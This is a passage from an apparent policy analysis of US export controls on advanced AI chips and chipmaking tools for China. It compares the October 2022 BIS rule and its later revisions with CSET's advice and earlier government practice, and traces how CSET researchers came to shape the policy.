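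### Matching 10,000 H100s with older chips

The table compares three Nvidia chips to show how many more chips and how much more power are needed when slower chips replace faster ones. It uses Nvidia's published specifications for the server versions, covering maximum power and peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Matching the peak speed of 10,000 H100s takes about 31,700 A100s (10,000 × 989/312).

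| Chip and launch year | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Chips needed | Power per chip | Power for all the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 10,000 | 700 W | 7.0 MW |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 31,700 | 400 W | 12.7 MW |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 79,100 | 300 W | 23.7 MW |

The V100 is two product generations behind the H100. Matching the H100 cluster takes about eight times as many V100s and 3.4 times as much power. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $12 million a year, a minor expense for a large technology company. Obtaining 79,100 V100s is harder, particularly for a country that has to make them in its own fabs.

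The calculation leaves out the links between chips. Chips exchange results throughout training, and they can sit idle waiting for data for longer when more of them share the work. The V100's links to other chips in the same server carry 300 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. If the V100s achieved 25 percent of their peak speed and the H100s 40 percent, the older cluster would need 1.6 times as many chips as the table shows, or about 127,000, drawing 38 megawatts. A larger cluster also breaks down more often. The H100 can do some of the work at twice the speed by using 8-bit arithmetic, which the V100 was not built for. The power figures exclude cooling and networking.

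However, the 79,100 older V100s together have roughly twice the memory bandwidth of the H100 cluster. Each V100 can read about 0.9 terabytes per second from its memory, compared with about 3.35 for each H100.

A two-generation lead makes a training run considerably more expensive but does not prevent it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China's supply should be judged by whether it can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory, not by the national total. CSIS judged that China had enough GPUs to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000, but expected a single frontier model to require millions by 2030 if trends continued. Matching one million H100s would take 7.9 million V100s and about 2.4 gigawatts, more than two large nuclear reactors produce.

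In the table, each generation a country falls behind multiplies the number of chips it needs by about 2.8 and the power by about 1.8. At that rate, a country four generations behind would need 63 times as many chips and 11 times as much power, and even a rich government would struggle to get that many chips. This is the strongest argument for Sullivan's aim. But Nvidia took five years to advance two generations, so widening a two-generation lead to four would take about five more years, even if China made no progress.

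### Whether controls can hold China back

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary whose department wrote the controls, came to doubt how much they could achieve. In December 2023 she was asking for more money to enforce them, and her remarks supplied the headline *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin 2023). A year later she told the Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that subsidies for American chipmaking mattered more than export controls (Ward and Fitch 2024, *Raimondo*). She described the controls as speed bumps (van Gerven 2025, *US Commerce Secretary*) and wanted the United States to win by innovating faster.

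This is close to the NSCAI's position. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) had already answered this view in a report on BIS, arguing that innovating faster would fail on its own because China subsidises its industries so heavily and acquires so much foreign technology, including by theft. The committee wanted the United States to invest and to deny China technology. Sullivan's speech also combined the two but put investment first.

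Others defend the controls as a temporary measure. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* argues that they were supposed to prolong the American advantage during a critical period, not to work perfectly forever. Chhabra likewise told ChinaTalk that the question was how long the United States and its allies could keep their advantage in chipmaking before China developed its own technology.

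Raimondo's description of the controls as speed bumps is compatible with this defence, since a speed bump causes a delay. The disagreement is over whether the delay outweighs the drawbacks of the controls. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, supports keeping advanced AI from the Chinese military but considers losing the whole Chinese market worse than the problem the controls address. This is hard to settle because Sullivan's aim sets no target. GAO could compare the two-generation practice with Chinese fabs and find that it had failed, but no measurement could show that a lead is as large as possible, and supporters can treat any remaining gap as a success.

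### Containment and retaliation

A fixed lead allows China to advance as long as the United States does too, whereas an unlimited lead implies that any Chinese progress in advanced chips is a problem. Seeking an unlimited lead therefore makes it easy for Beijing to describe the policy as containment. According to American Affairs, Xi Jinping told President Biden in an April 2024 call that the controls were meant to "suppress China's trade and technology development". He apparently treated them as a red line almost as serious as American support for Taiwan's independence.

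Sullivan replies that the administration planned for retaliation before it acted. He told Schneider in *Jake Sullivan* that the controls followed a theory of "small yard, high fence", or strict protection for a small number of technologies, to avoid a massive reaction. In his view, that reaction came only after President Trump imposed tariffs of 145 percent. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the administration's approach in its later years was to compete "like hell" while using diplomacy to keep the rivalry from becoming a conflict.

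Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the US chip controls pushed Beijing into building a serious export control system of its own. On 4 April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements and magnets made with them. American missile guidance systems need such magnets, and Triolo expects it to take years to replace the supply.

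The timing gives each of them some support. China introduced the licences two and a half years after the October rule but only two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, which suggests the tariffs were the immediate cause. But China had already banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The restraint Sullivan describes may have delayed retaliation without preventing it. He also conceded that the administration had known about America's dependence on Chinese rare earths and moved too slowly to reduce it.

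### The size of the yard

The phrase "small yard, high fence" gives officials no way to choose which technologies belong in the yard. Triolo complains that Sullivan named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as national security priorities, which together cover entire supply chains. The complaint goes further than Sullivan's speech, which called for leadership in all three fields but gave only advanced logic and memory chips as examples of where the lead should be as large as possible. Still, Sullivan introduced those examples with "such as", which left room for more, and Chhabra's tests exclude some technologies without setting an outer limit on the yard.

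Triolo's criticism of the technical thresholds is stronger. The October 2022 rule treated logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres as advanced, although the leading companies had moved on to 7 and 5. Officials tightened the limits on AI chips in 2023, and restricted the H20 in April 2025 because it was so useful for running trained models. A 16-nanometre limit makes sense if the aim is the largest possible lead, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that the controls cover only a "small yard" of technologies.

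Triolo would return to a sliding scale, with clear performance limits that officials update regularly. Lutnick's plan to sell China only America's fourth-best chip follows the same logic. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that the Trump administration still officially wants to keep the most advanced chips from China, but complains that its policy has drifted. A sliding scale would preserve sales and some American influence over Chinese developers. It would also let those developers replace their chips every few years, so the gap in the cluster calculation would stay near eight to one and never reach 63 to one.

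### The AI Diffusion Rule

If a rival can make up for worse chips by using more of them, a government that wants the largest possible lead has to monitor the rival's total computing power. It also has to monitor other countries, because Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad and smugglers can ship chips through third countries. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licence requirements for advanced chips to the whole world.

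The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips with few restrictions, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost entirely cut off. For most of the rest, BIS limited each country's purchases through 2027 to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, though approved data-centre companies could exceed the limit. The limit counted total processing performance rather than the number of chips, so 10,000 H100s used up as much of it as 31,700 A100s, and a country could not get around it by buying older controlled chips in bulk.

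The rule also restricted exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed models. *America's plan to control global AI*, from Henry Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes the whole scheme as a bet on scaling. The bet is that the best AI will need enormous numbers of chips that only American companies can supply, which would let the United States decide which countries get it. Farrell saw DeepSeek's results as possible evidence against that bet.

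Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* traces the rule to the belief that a delay of a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage, and objects that scaling seems to have stalled. That objection is weaker now, since AI models have continued to improve quickly. But even with continued progress, the rule was justified only if the few years gained mattered enough to outweigh the harm of limiting sales to more than a hundred countries that were not America's rivals.

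On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The controls on China remained, as did the problem of chips reaching it through other countries. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, a bill against such diversion.

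## The October 2022 rule and where each part came from

Most parts of the October 2022 rule had a precedent in government practice, a counterpart in CSET's publications, or both. But the United States went against CSET's published advice in its two most important choices, stopping sales of top chips to every buyer in China and adopting the rule alone.

### Controls on chips for China before 2022

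In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security put China's National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List. The university had used American processors to build the supercomputer Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine, and officials believed both machines contributed to work on nuclear explosives. That year the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for Tianhe-2. The bureau repeated its reasons for the listing in the 2022 rule.

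The refusal did not work well. Flynn thought it had encouraged China to design its own processors, such as those in TaihuLight. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* described how shell companies kept buying the banned Intel chips, which the university used in new supercomputers. Both accounts can be true, since they concern different machines. If so, the policy gave China a reason to replace American chips without reliably keeping them from its military.

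Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that need controls, and to ask for public comments before restricting them. BIS was reviewing AI chips and chipmaking tools under this section by 2020. In October 2022, citing urgency, it instead used other powers in the act that let it impose controls without first publishing a proposal. The act helps explain how BIS could move so quickly, but it did not determine what the rule contained.

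BIS tried out two other parts of the rule on single companies in 2020. In May it used the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to stop foreign fabs from making chips Huawei had designed, and in August it extended this to chips Huawei bought from other designers. CSIS reported that the restrictions forced HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, out of the market for several years. This gave officials evidence that they could stop TSMC from serving a Chinese customer.

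The second company was the chipmaker SMIC, which BIS added to the Entity List in December 2020. This listing was much weaker than Huawei's. BIS applied a presumption of denial only to licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and decided other applications case by case. Few chipmaking tools met that test because most work at several nodes. SMIC could keep buying tools for its 14-nanometre line and use many of them for more advanced chips.

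### The limit for AI chips

The first sign of the new policy came on 1 September 2022, when Nvidia and AMD disclosed letters from the Commerce Department that restricted their best chips for China. The October rule replaced these letters with a technical limit for every company. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, came to 4,800 or more.
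- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions and leaving out traffic to its working memory.

Multiplying by bit length allows a fair comparison between speeds measured on numbers of different lengths, because a chip does more operations per second on shorter numbers. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. BIS used the highest speed the manufacturer advertised, but did not count the speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

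Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 exceeded the first limit by 4 percent, and its links, at 600 gigabytes per second, met the second exactly. This close match suggests that officials set the limits with the A100 in mind.

Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same calculating speed but slower links. It made the H800 from the newer H100 in the same way. The table takes the link speeds for the Chinese versions from CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* and the other speeds from Nvidia's published figures.

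| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Score | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence needed for China in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 300 | No |

The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so it did not cover the A800. It did not cover the H800 either, even though that chip's computing power was more than three times the threshold.

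Slower links lengthen training, but often not by much. Suppose an A100 spends 80 percent of a training run calculating and 20 percent waiting for data from other chips. On an A800 the waiting takes one and a half times as long, so the run takes 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1 times as long. A 10 percent delay is a minor drawback for a chip that a company can buy legally, and engineers can reduce the delay by having the chip calculate while data is in transit.

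BIS included link speed so that American companies could keep selling chips for video game hardware in China. Those chips also do many calculations at once, but they work inside a single machine and do not need fast links to thousands of other chips. CSIS later judged that BIS had put too much weight on link speed, and argued that manufacturers could sell chips with "configurable" speeds for buyers to raise afterwards. The rule did cover chips "programmable to have" the faster links, but not chips whose manufacturer had made the links permanently slower.

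Performance limits were much older than CSET. BIS already controlled computers by adjusted peak performance, which counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. AI chips do most of their work on shorter numbers, so the old measure greatly understated their power. CSET had also proposed technical limits in *Silicon Twist* but opposed an embargo, whereas BIS attached a presumption of denial to its limit.

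### Supercomputers

A separate control covered supercomputers, regardless of who owned them. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, enough space for about 400 racks of equipment. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips. By Nvidia's figures, that many V100s can perform 78 quadrillion 64-bit or 157 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, which is below both thresholds.

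Exporters needed a licence for many lesser chips if they knew the chips were going into such a machine in China. These included a new class that began at 8 trillion operations per second, far below the A100.

This part of the rule extended the listings BIS had made since 2015. BIS listed four organisations over supercomputers in 2015, five more in 2019 and seven in April 2021, among them the chip designer Phytium. A listed organisation could get around each listing by using a new shell company. The October 2022 rule defined the machine instead of its owner, so BIS no longer had to name every buyer, but the rule also restricted large computers for weather forecasting or medical research. Khan and Flynn had the narrower aim of refusing chips to the Chinese military and state surveillance agencies.

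### Factories and chipmaking equipment

BIS set three limits for fabs in China, and a fab that reached any of them counted as advanced:

- **Logic chips:** a node of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or transistors that are not flat.
- **NAND flash memory**, which stores data when the power is off: 128 or more layers of memory cells.
- **DRAM**, a computer's working memory: a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. The half-pitch is half the distance between repeated lines on the chip.

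An exporter needed a licence to send such a fab any item covered by BIS's regulations, even a common spare part. If the exporter did not know how advanced the fab was, it still needed a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technical information, so it had a reason to find out.

The control was much broader than the SMIC listing because it applied to every advanced fab in China instead of one company, started at 16 nanometres instead of 10, and dropped the test of whether advanced production uniquely required the item. The limit for logic chips closely matches published research. Khan had favoured starting at 28 or 16 nanometres, and the NSCAI had aimed at 16 and below.

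The memory limits have no close counterpart in the CSET proposals, which set thresholds by logic node, but they fit the state of Chinese industry. CSIS concluded that the US government was trying to put two existing operations out of business, SMIC's 14-nanometre line and the most advanced flash memory plants of YMTC, which Apple had considered as a supplier for iPhones sold in China. A policy of staying two generations ahead would not have restricted older production.

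BIS also put 11 types of machine on the control list for all of China. All 11 deposit thin films, mostly the metals that connect transistors. One type, for example, can deposit tungsten or cobalt without gaps in holes less than 40 nanometres wide and more than five times as deep. The new list contained no lithography machines, although CSET considered lithography China's worst chokepoint. American companies are strong in deposition but do not make the best lithography machines. BIS in effect chose Khan's option 1B, controls on tools other than lithography, but it acted without the other toolmaking countries that Khan had wanted to join.

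The last control in this group, aimed at Chinese toolmakers, required exporters to get a licence for any item they knew would help to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. CSET had recommended controls on components, and BIS applied the idea very broadly. Its definition of chipmaking equipment included lithography tools that print features smaller than 2.5 micrometres, a size that leading chipmakers passed around 1980. Chinese toolmakers therefore could not freely buy American parts even to build tools for fabs making older chips, though those fabs could still buy many American tools.

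BIS expected the rule to add about 1,700 licence applications a year, including 1,600 for chips and computers, 50 for the listed machines and 25 for the fab and toolmaking controls.

### Limits on what Americans can do

A control on goods does not cover an American engineer who repairs a Japanese machine in Shanghai. The 2018 act gave BIS a way to restrict the engineer by providing for controls on activities of "US persons" that support nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, or foreign military intelligence services. Before October 2022, these controls generally applied only if the person knew about the forbidden use.

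BIS argued that military-civil fusion made such knowledge hard to obtain. It gave notice that work for an advanced Chinese fab could support weapons programmes. Under the notice, Americans therefore needed a licence to ship items to the fab, arrange shipments or service its machines, even when the items were entirely foreign. This is a broad reading of a law about weapons, because it treats a fab that makes phone chips the same as one that supplies a missile factory.

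The provision could affect fabs much faster than a ban on new machines, because fabs rely on their suppliers' engineers to solve problems and make repairs on site, as Fujian Jinhua had found. Its purpose matches the advice of Khan and Flynn, who had also wanted to end foreign repairs, but its legal method came from older controls on weapons.

### Foreign-made chips and the Huawei precedent

The rule added three FDPR provisions. One covered advanced AI chips going to China, another items for Chinese supercomputers, and the third a wide range of products for 28 organisations already on the Entity List. The 28 included supercomputing centres, chip designers and Chinese AI companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

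BIS clearly adapted the third provision from its own Huawei rule. The Huawei version names 16 classes of American software and technology that can bring a foreign product under US law. The version for the 28 organisations repeats all 16, adds two for encryption, and keeps most of the remaining wording. Khan had listed an FDPR for chips among his options in January 2021, but only as a fallback, and the Huawei version was already in force by then.

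CSIS thought the provision was meant to put the listed chip designers out of business, and was surprised that Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips, was missing from the list. BIS added Cambricon to the Entity List that December.

Chinese designers that were not on the list also lost access to foreign fabs for their best chips. If a Chinese company used American software to design a chip above the new limit, it needed a BIS licence to send the production files out of China. BIS said Chinese-designed chips had been diverted to the military before, and Phytium was the best-known example. The rule put few restrictions on ordinary sales of general-purpose design software, which fits Khan's advice to keep most controls on such software in reserve.

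The table compares each part of the rule with CSET's advice and with earlier government practice.

| Part of the rule | CSET's published advice | Earlier government practice |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Technical limits match; refusing all buyers conflicts | Performance limits for computers |
| Supercomputers | Partial match: refuse military users | Entity listings since 2015 |
| Advanced logic fabs | Match: start at 16 nm | SMIC listing of 2020, much widened |
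| Advanced memory fabs | No close counterpart | Listing of one company, Fujian Jinhua |
| Deposition tools | Match on tools; acting alone conflicts | Case-by-case licensing of listed tools |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Match, but broader | No close counterpart |
| US persons | Match in purpose | Limits on help for weapons programmes |
| FDPR | Match, but as a fallback | Huawei rule of 2020 |

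Agreement with CSET's advice is strongest on fabs and tools. For the FDPR and supercomputers, government precedent is the simpler explanation.

### The two largest departures from CSET's advice

CSET had wanted the US to keep allowing chip sales to civilian users in China, but BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for every buyer, even an American company with a data centre in China. BIS made an exception for equipment going to American- and allied-owned fabs in China, but not for chips.

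Nvidia had a lot to lose, since it made 95 percent of AI chip sales in China by one estimate that CSIS cited. Much of that position came from CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on Nvidia's chips. Switching to another chip means solving many problems that CUDA already solves, so Chinese chip designers had struggled to attract customers. A ban would send Nvidia's Chinese customers to those designers, which was also Flynn's objection to restricting chips before tools.

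CSIS agreed that the objection was valid against a ban on chips alone, but argued that the other parts of the October rule answered it. Chinese designers might gain customers, but they could not have their best chips made abroad, and Chinese fabs could not get the American tools needed to make them at home. This is a good answer if the controls on tools work, but in October 2022 they were incomplete because Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell advanced tools to China.

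That gap resulted from the second departure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed unilateral controls on equipment, which CSET had advised against in May 2022. BIS promised to replace them if an international export control group adopted similar ones. In October 2023, a member of Congress feared that foreign products would replace American ones, and BIS replied that it shared concerns about unilateral controls putting American companies at a disadvantage.

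BIS defended its haste more firmly. When some companies asked for longer notice, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The same reasoning applies to waiting for allies, since negotiations also give buyers time. But acting before the allies did not stop Chinese fabs from stockpiling machines that only the allies could withhold.

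### The revision of October 2023

BIS received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand it. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the chip limit in its October 2023 revision.

The revision, about a year after the original rule, dropped link speed as a criterion, so a chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence however slow its links were. This covered the A800 and the H800.

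A limit on total performance alone would also have let a designer divide one powerful chip into several smaller ones, each below 4,800, which a buyer could connect again in a data centre. BIS therefore added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explained that this measure was meant to stop buyers from using a larger number of small chips in place of one restricted chip.

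For the most powerful class of data-centre chips, a licence was now necessary if the score was at least 4,800, or if it was at least 1,600 and the density was at least 5.92. The A800 has an area of 826 square millimetres:

4,992 / 826 ≈ 6.04

The Nvidia chip exceeded both limits. If Nvidia had split the same design into three equal chips, each would have scored 1,664 with the same density, and the rule would have covered them too. Four equal chips would have scored 1,248 each and fallen outside the rule, but the buyer would then have needed four times as many.

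A second class covered less powerful data-centre chips in either of two ranges. The first was a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. The second was a score of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment, Advanced Computing*. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, were not covered if they scored below 4,800. For some restricted chips, exporters could notify BIS and wait 25 days for an answer instead of applying for a full licence.

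The revision kept the old performance limit of 4,800 and added a density test, according to the National Law Review. A chip that scores 2,000 is not controlled if its density is low enough. CSIS oversimplifies when it describes the revision as lowering the limit from 4,800 to 1,600.

Nvidia used that freedom to design the H20. By its published figures, the H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a chip of about 814 square millimetres. Its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, below 3.2. Raimondo had warned that she would control any chip redesigned around the limits "the very next day", but the government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025.

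BIS also extended the chip controls to more than 40 other countries to stop buyers from sending chips on to China. Companies headquartered in China or any of these countries needed a licence for restricted chips, even for use elsewhere. BIS would presume approval for most destinations outside China and other countries under US arms embargoes, so it would mainly use the licences to see who was buying.

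### Memory and foreign-made tools in December 2024

The H20 was slow at calculation but could read about 4 terabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. A chip running a trained language model has to read the model's parameters over and over, so memory speed often limits its performance more than calculation speed does. The 2022 rule explicitly excluded traffic to working memory from its link-speed test, and the 2023 revision did not count it either.

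In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself. Its rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), justified this by the memory's importance for advanced AI and supercomputers. The restriction applies to memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. According to CSIS, this covers HBM2E (an improved second-generation type) and everything newer.

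High-bandwidth memory fits CSET's idea of a chokepoint well. In 2023 South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung had 53 and 38 percent of the market, and the American company Micron had the remaining 9 percent. Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E, and Huawei's best AI chips depended on Samsung's. BIS put the memory in the same control-list entry as AI chips. The FDPR already covered that entry, so the control also applied to memory made in South Korea.

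The new control applied to memory that Chinese chip designers such as Huawei would buy for their own chips. It did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so for four months Nvidia could still sell the H20, with that memory inside, to the Chinese designers' customers.

The other main addition was an FDPR for chipmaking equipment. Until then, an American toolmaker could legally supply an advanced Chinese fab from a factory abroad if no US persons took part. CSET had drawn attention to these foreign factories in *Preserving the Chokepoints*. In 2024 BIS acknowledged that Chinese companies of concern had kept buying foreign-made tools that depended on American technology.

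The equipment FDPR came in two versions. One applied to certain advanced machines going to China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The other applied to a longer list of machines going to particular organisations that BIS considered important to advanced chip production. CSIS counted 16 of these organisations and 140 further additions to the Entity List.

Both versions could cover a machine because of a single chip inside it. Nearly every modern chipmaking machine contains a chip, and American tools are so common in fabs that BIS told exporters to presume that any chip had been made with at least one of them. Almost any chipmaking machine could therefore, in principle, fall under US law. BIS then exempted exports from a list of countries that included Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. The United States had claimed the power to control chipmaking tools on its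 own but mostly did not use it against the two allies it most needed.

The 2022 rule applied only to the particular "facility" that made advanced chips, so a seller could still supply an older fab next door. In one case, an overhead track carried wafers between an advanced SMIC fab and an older one, and the two worked as a single factory. In the 2024 rules, BIS also told sellers to treat such a physical connection as a warning sign and to resolve it before shipping.

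### What Buchanan would have done differently

Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that he would have used performance density in 2022 instead of 2023, and would have restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier. The first change would have covered the A800 and the H800 before Nvidia sold any. Earlier memory controls would have made it harder for Huawei to build AI chips while Chinese companies were still learning to make such memory.

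He also described a more aggressive option for equipment, in which the United States would have used the FDPR to block sales of advanced machines to China, as it did with chips, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed to a drawback of negotiating: exports of chipmaking equipment to China had roughly doubled after the controls began. An immediate ban might have prevented many of those sales. But it would have imposed American law on ASML and Tokyo Electron against their governments' wishes, and the United States would still have needed those governments' help to enforce it.

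CSET had wanted the allies to agree first. In hindsight, Buchanan would have departed further from that advice, and he regretted that the administration had not used more of its power over the allies. He conceded that senior officials had to weigh concerns that he did not, and said his own view had always been "maximalist".

He was less sure that the government could enforce the controls. He said the best argument against the policy was that BIS had too little money and staff to carry it out, though nobody had made that argument to him at the time. He disagreed that the United States should therefore have done less, but said he would have strengthened enforcement along with the controls.

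## How the ideas reached the government

Much of the October 2022 rule resembles CSET's publications, but most of it also resembles what the government was already doing. Comparing the texts therefore cannot show whether officials drew on CSET's work or on existing government practice. Determining that requires evidence about the officials' backgrounds, what they disagreed about and what settled the argument.

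### Four kinds of influence

Research can give officials an idea, evidence that helps settle a dispute, people to do the work, or arguments for defending the resulting policy in public, and each kind of influence needs different proof.

| What research supplied | What would prove it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| An idea | Records or testimony that officials adopted a measure because of the research and had not already planned it | A report and a rule that look alike |
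| Evidence | A finding that changed a decision or settled a dispute | Officials who had read the report |
| People | Researchers who had power over the rule, got their posts because of their research, and acted differently from the likely alternatives | A former researcher on the staff list |
| A public justification | Speeches or official documents that rely on the research's arguments | Praise from a think tank afterwards |

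A former researcher might persuade White House colleagues with one argument and then defend the resulting policy in public with another. Anyone who searched the rule for the researcher's earlier arguments would then find none of them, even though the researcher had influenced it.

### From CSET to the White House

Sullivan told Schneider that he created a technology directorate "from whole cloth" at the National Security Council (NSC), whose White House staff coordinate foreign and defence policy across departments. Chhabra came from CSET to run the directorate. Others from CSET and the NSCAI joined the administration around the same time.

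| Official | Came from | Posts under Biden |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of CSET | Deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, working for both the NSC and the White House science office |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET | NSC senior director for technology and national security |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow at CSET | NSC director for technology and national security, and counselor to the commerce secretary |
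| Ben Buchanan | Researcher at CSET | Several White House posts, later special adviser on AI |
| Chris McGuire | State Department, on loan to the NSCAI as director of research | White House science office, then the NSC |

Khan has degrees in physics and law and has worked as an intellectual property lawyer, according to his IFP staff biography, *Saif Khan*. McGuire was a career civil servant who had worked on nuclear arms control and negotiated with Russia. He said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that he changed fields partly because he expected emerging technology to be as strategically important in this century as nuclear technology was in the last.

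Work on the controls began before most of these people had started their government jobs. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that officials had instructions as early as the presidential transition to start on controls for chipmaking equipment. They then extended that plan to limit AI chips and to use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to stop foreign companies from selling such chips to China.

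The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the fullest account of the next steps. McGuire, Chhabra and the NSC's international economics staff looked for chokepoints in the supply chain and for legal powers to use them. The directorate also consulted the Pentagon and had informal contacts with the leading AI laboratories. Its staff assumed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with computing power, so that a small restriction imposed early would have a large effect later. They set out their approach in an internal strategy paper. The Principals Committee, the NSC's cabinet-level body, had approved it by the summer of 2021, and the staff had a first plan for the controls by late 2021.

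Not everyone in the group was certain that scaling would continue. McGuire recalled that some colleagues were completely convinced, while he was closer to thinking it a strong possibility. They agreed on the policy anyway, because they expected it to be worthwhile whether or not scaling continued. That argument depended on the controls doing little harm if AI turned out to matter less than expected, and other departments did not accept that the harm would be small.

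The plan for China also influenced policy towards Russia. At a Christmas party in 2021, with Russian troops massing on Ukraine's border, Sullivan asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China, according to two people who spoke to The Wire China. Washington used the FDPR against Russia immediately after the invasion in February 2022, before it announced the controls on China.

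### The dispute between departments

The departments agreed that some controls were necessary, but the NSC, the Pentagon and the Departments of State and Energy wanted to go further than the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative did. Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, supported the Treasury's argument for keeping China dependent on American technology, and Raimondo leaned toward it too. The NSC's side replied that Xi was already trying to replace American technology, so further sales would do little to keep China dependent and would help its military and hackers build AI models sooner.

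Biden sided with the NSC. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he reasoned that, as a matter of common sense, the United States should not give China technology that could endanger American lives. Former officials also remember him asking for narrow, "surgical" controls.

The date of Biden's decision is less clear. The Wire China reports that he signed off by early 2022, while the Carnegie Endowment describes a long debate that delayed the rule until October. Both could be right if he approved the policy early and the departments kept arguing about the limits. The drafting also took time. Three weeks after the announcement, Alan Estevez, who led BIS, said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that the rule might be the most complex the bureau had ever issued.

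### What the companies did

The Carnegie Endowment describes "withering" opposition from industry. One NSC official called the lobbying by Nvidia and similar companies a "scorched-earth campaign" that exaggerated the damage to American business. Carnegie doubts the companies' warnings because demand for advanced chips was growing elsewhere and manufacturers could not make enough of them. It concludes that lobbying and the dispute between departments delayed the decision and made the rule more cautious.

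The timing of this campaign is uncertain. Carnegie also reports that officials kept the scale of their plans secret, and The Wire China found that the 2022 controls caught Nvidia off guard. Companies could have lobbied against controls in general, but they could not easily have fought a detailed plan they had not seen. Some of what officials remember may come from the later dispute over the 2023 revision. By one account, the Commerce Department proposed during that dispute that Nvidia be allowed to sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, and the White House and the other three departments refused.

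Accounts of the toolmakers' position also conflict. Carnegie says they were more supportive than the chipmakers because they depended less on China. That is hard to reconcile with Khan's figures for how much Chinese fabs spent on foreign tools. After the rule came out, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research complained that it put them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. They hired a well-known lobbyist's firm and sent many letters to Congress and federal agencies.

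A person familiar with the toolmakers' discussions told The Wire China that the companies' cooperative manner had persuaded many officials that narrowly targeted rules would work. The toolmakers kept much of their Chinese business as a result, and this person thought the government might have made a mistake. Nvidia had less success, and a former senior Commerce official thought the company might have influenced where the limit was set if it had not opposed having one at all.

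### August to October 2022

By the summer of 2022 officials had two reasons to hurry. They wanted the controls in place before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100, which was about to enter full production, and talks with Japan and the Netherlands were moving slowly.

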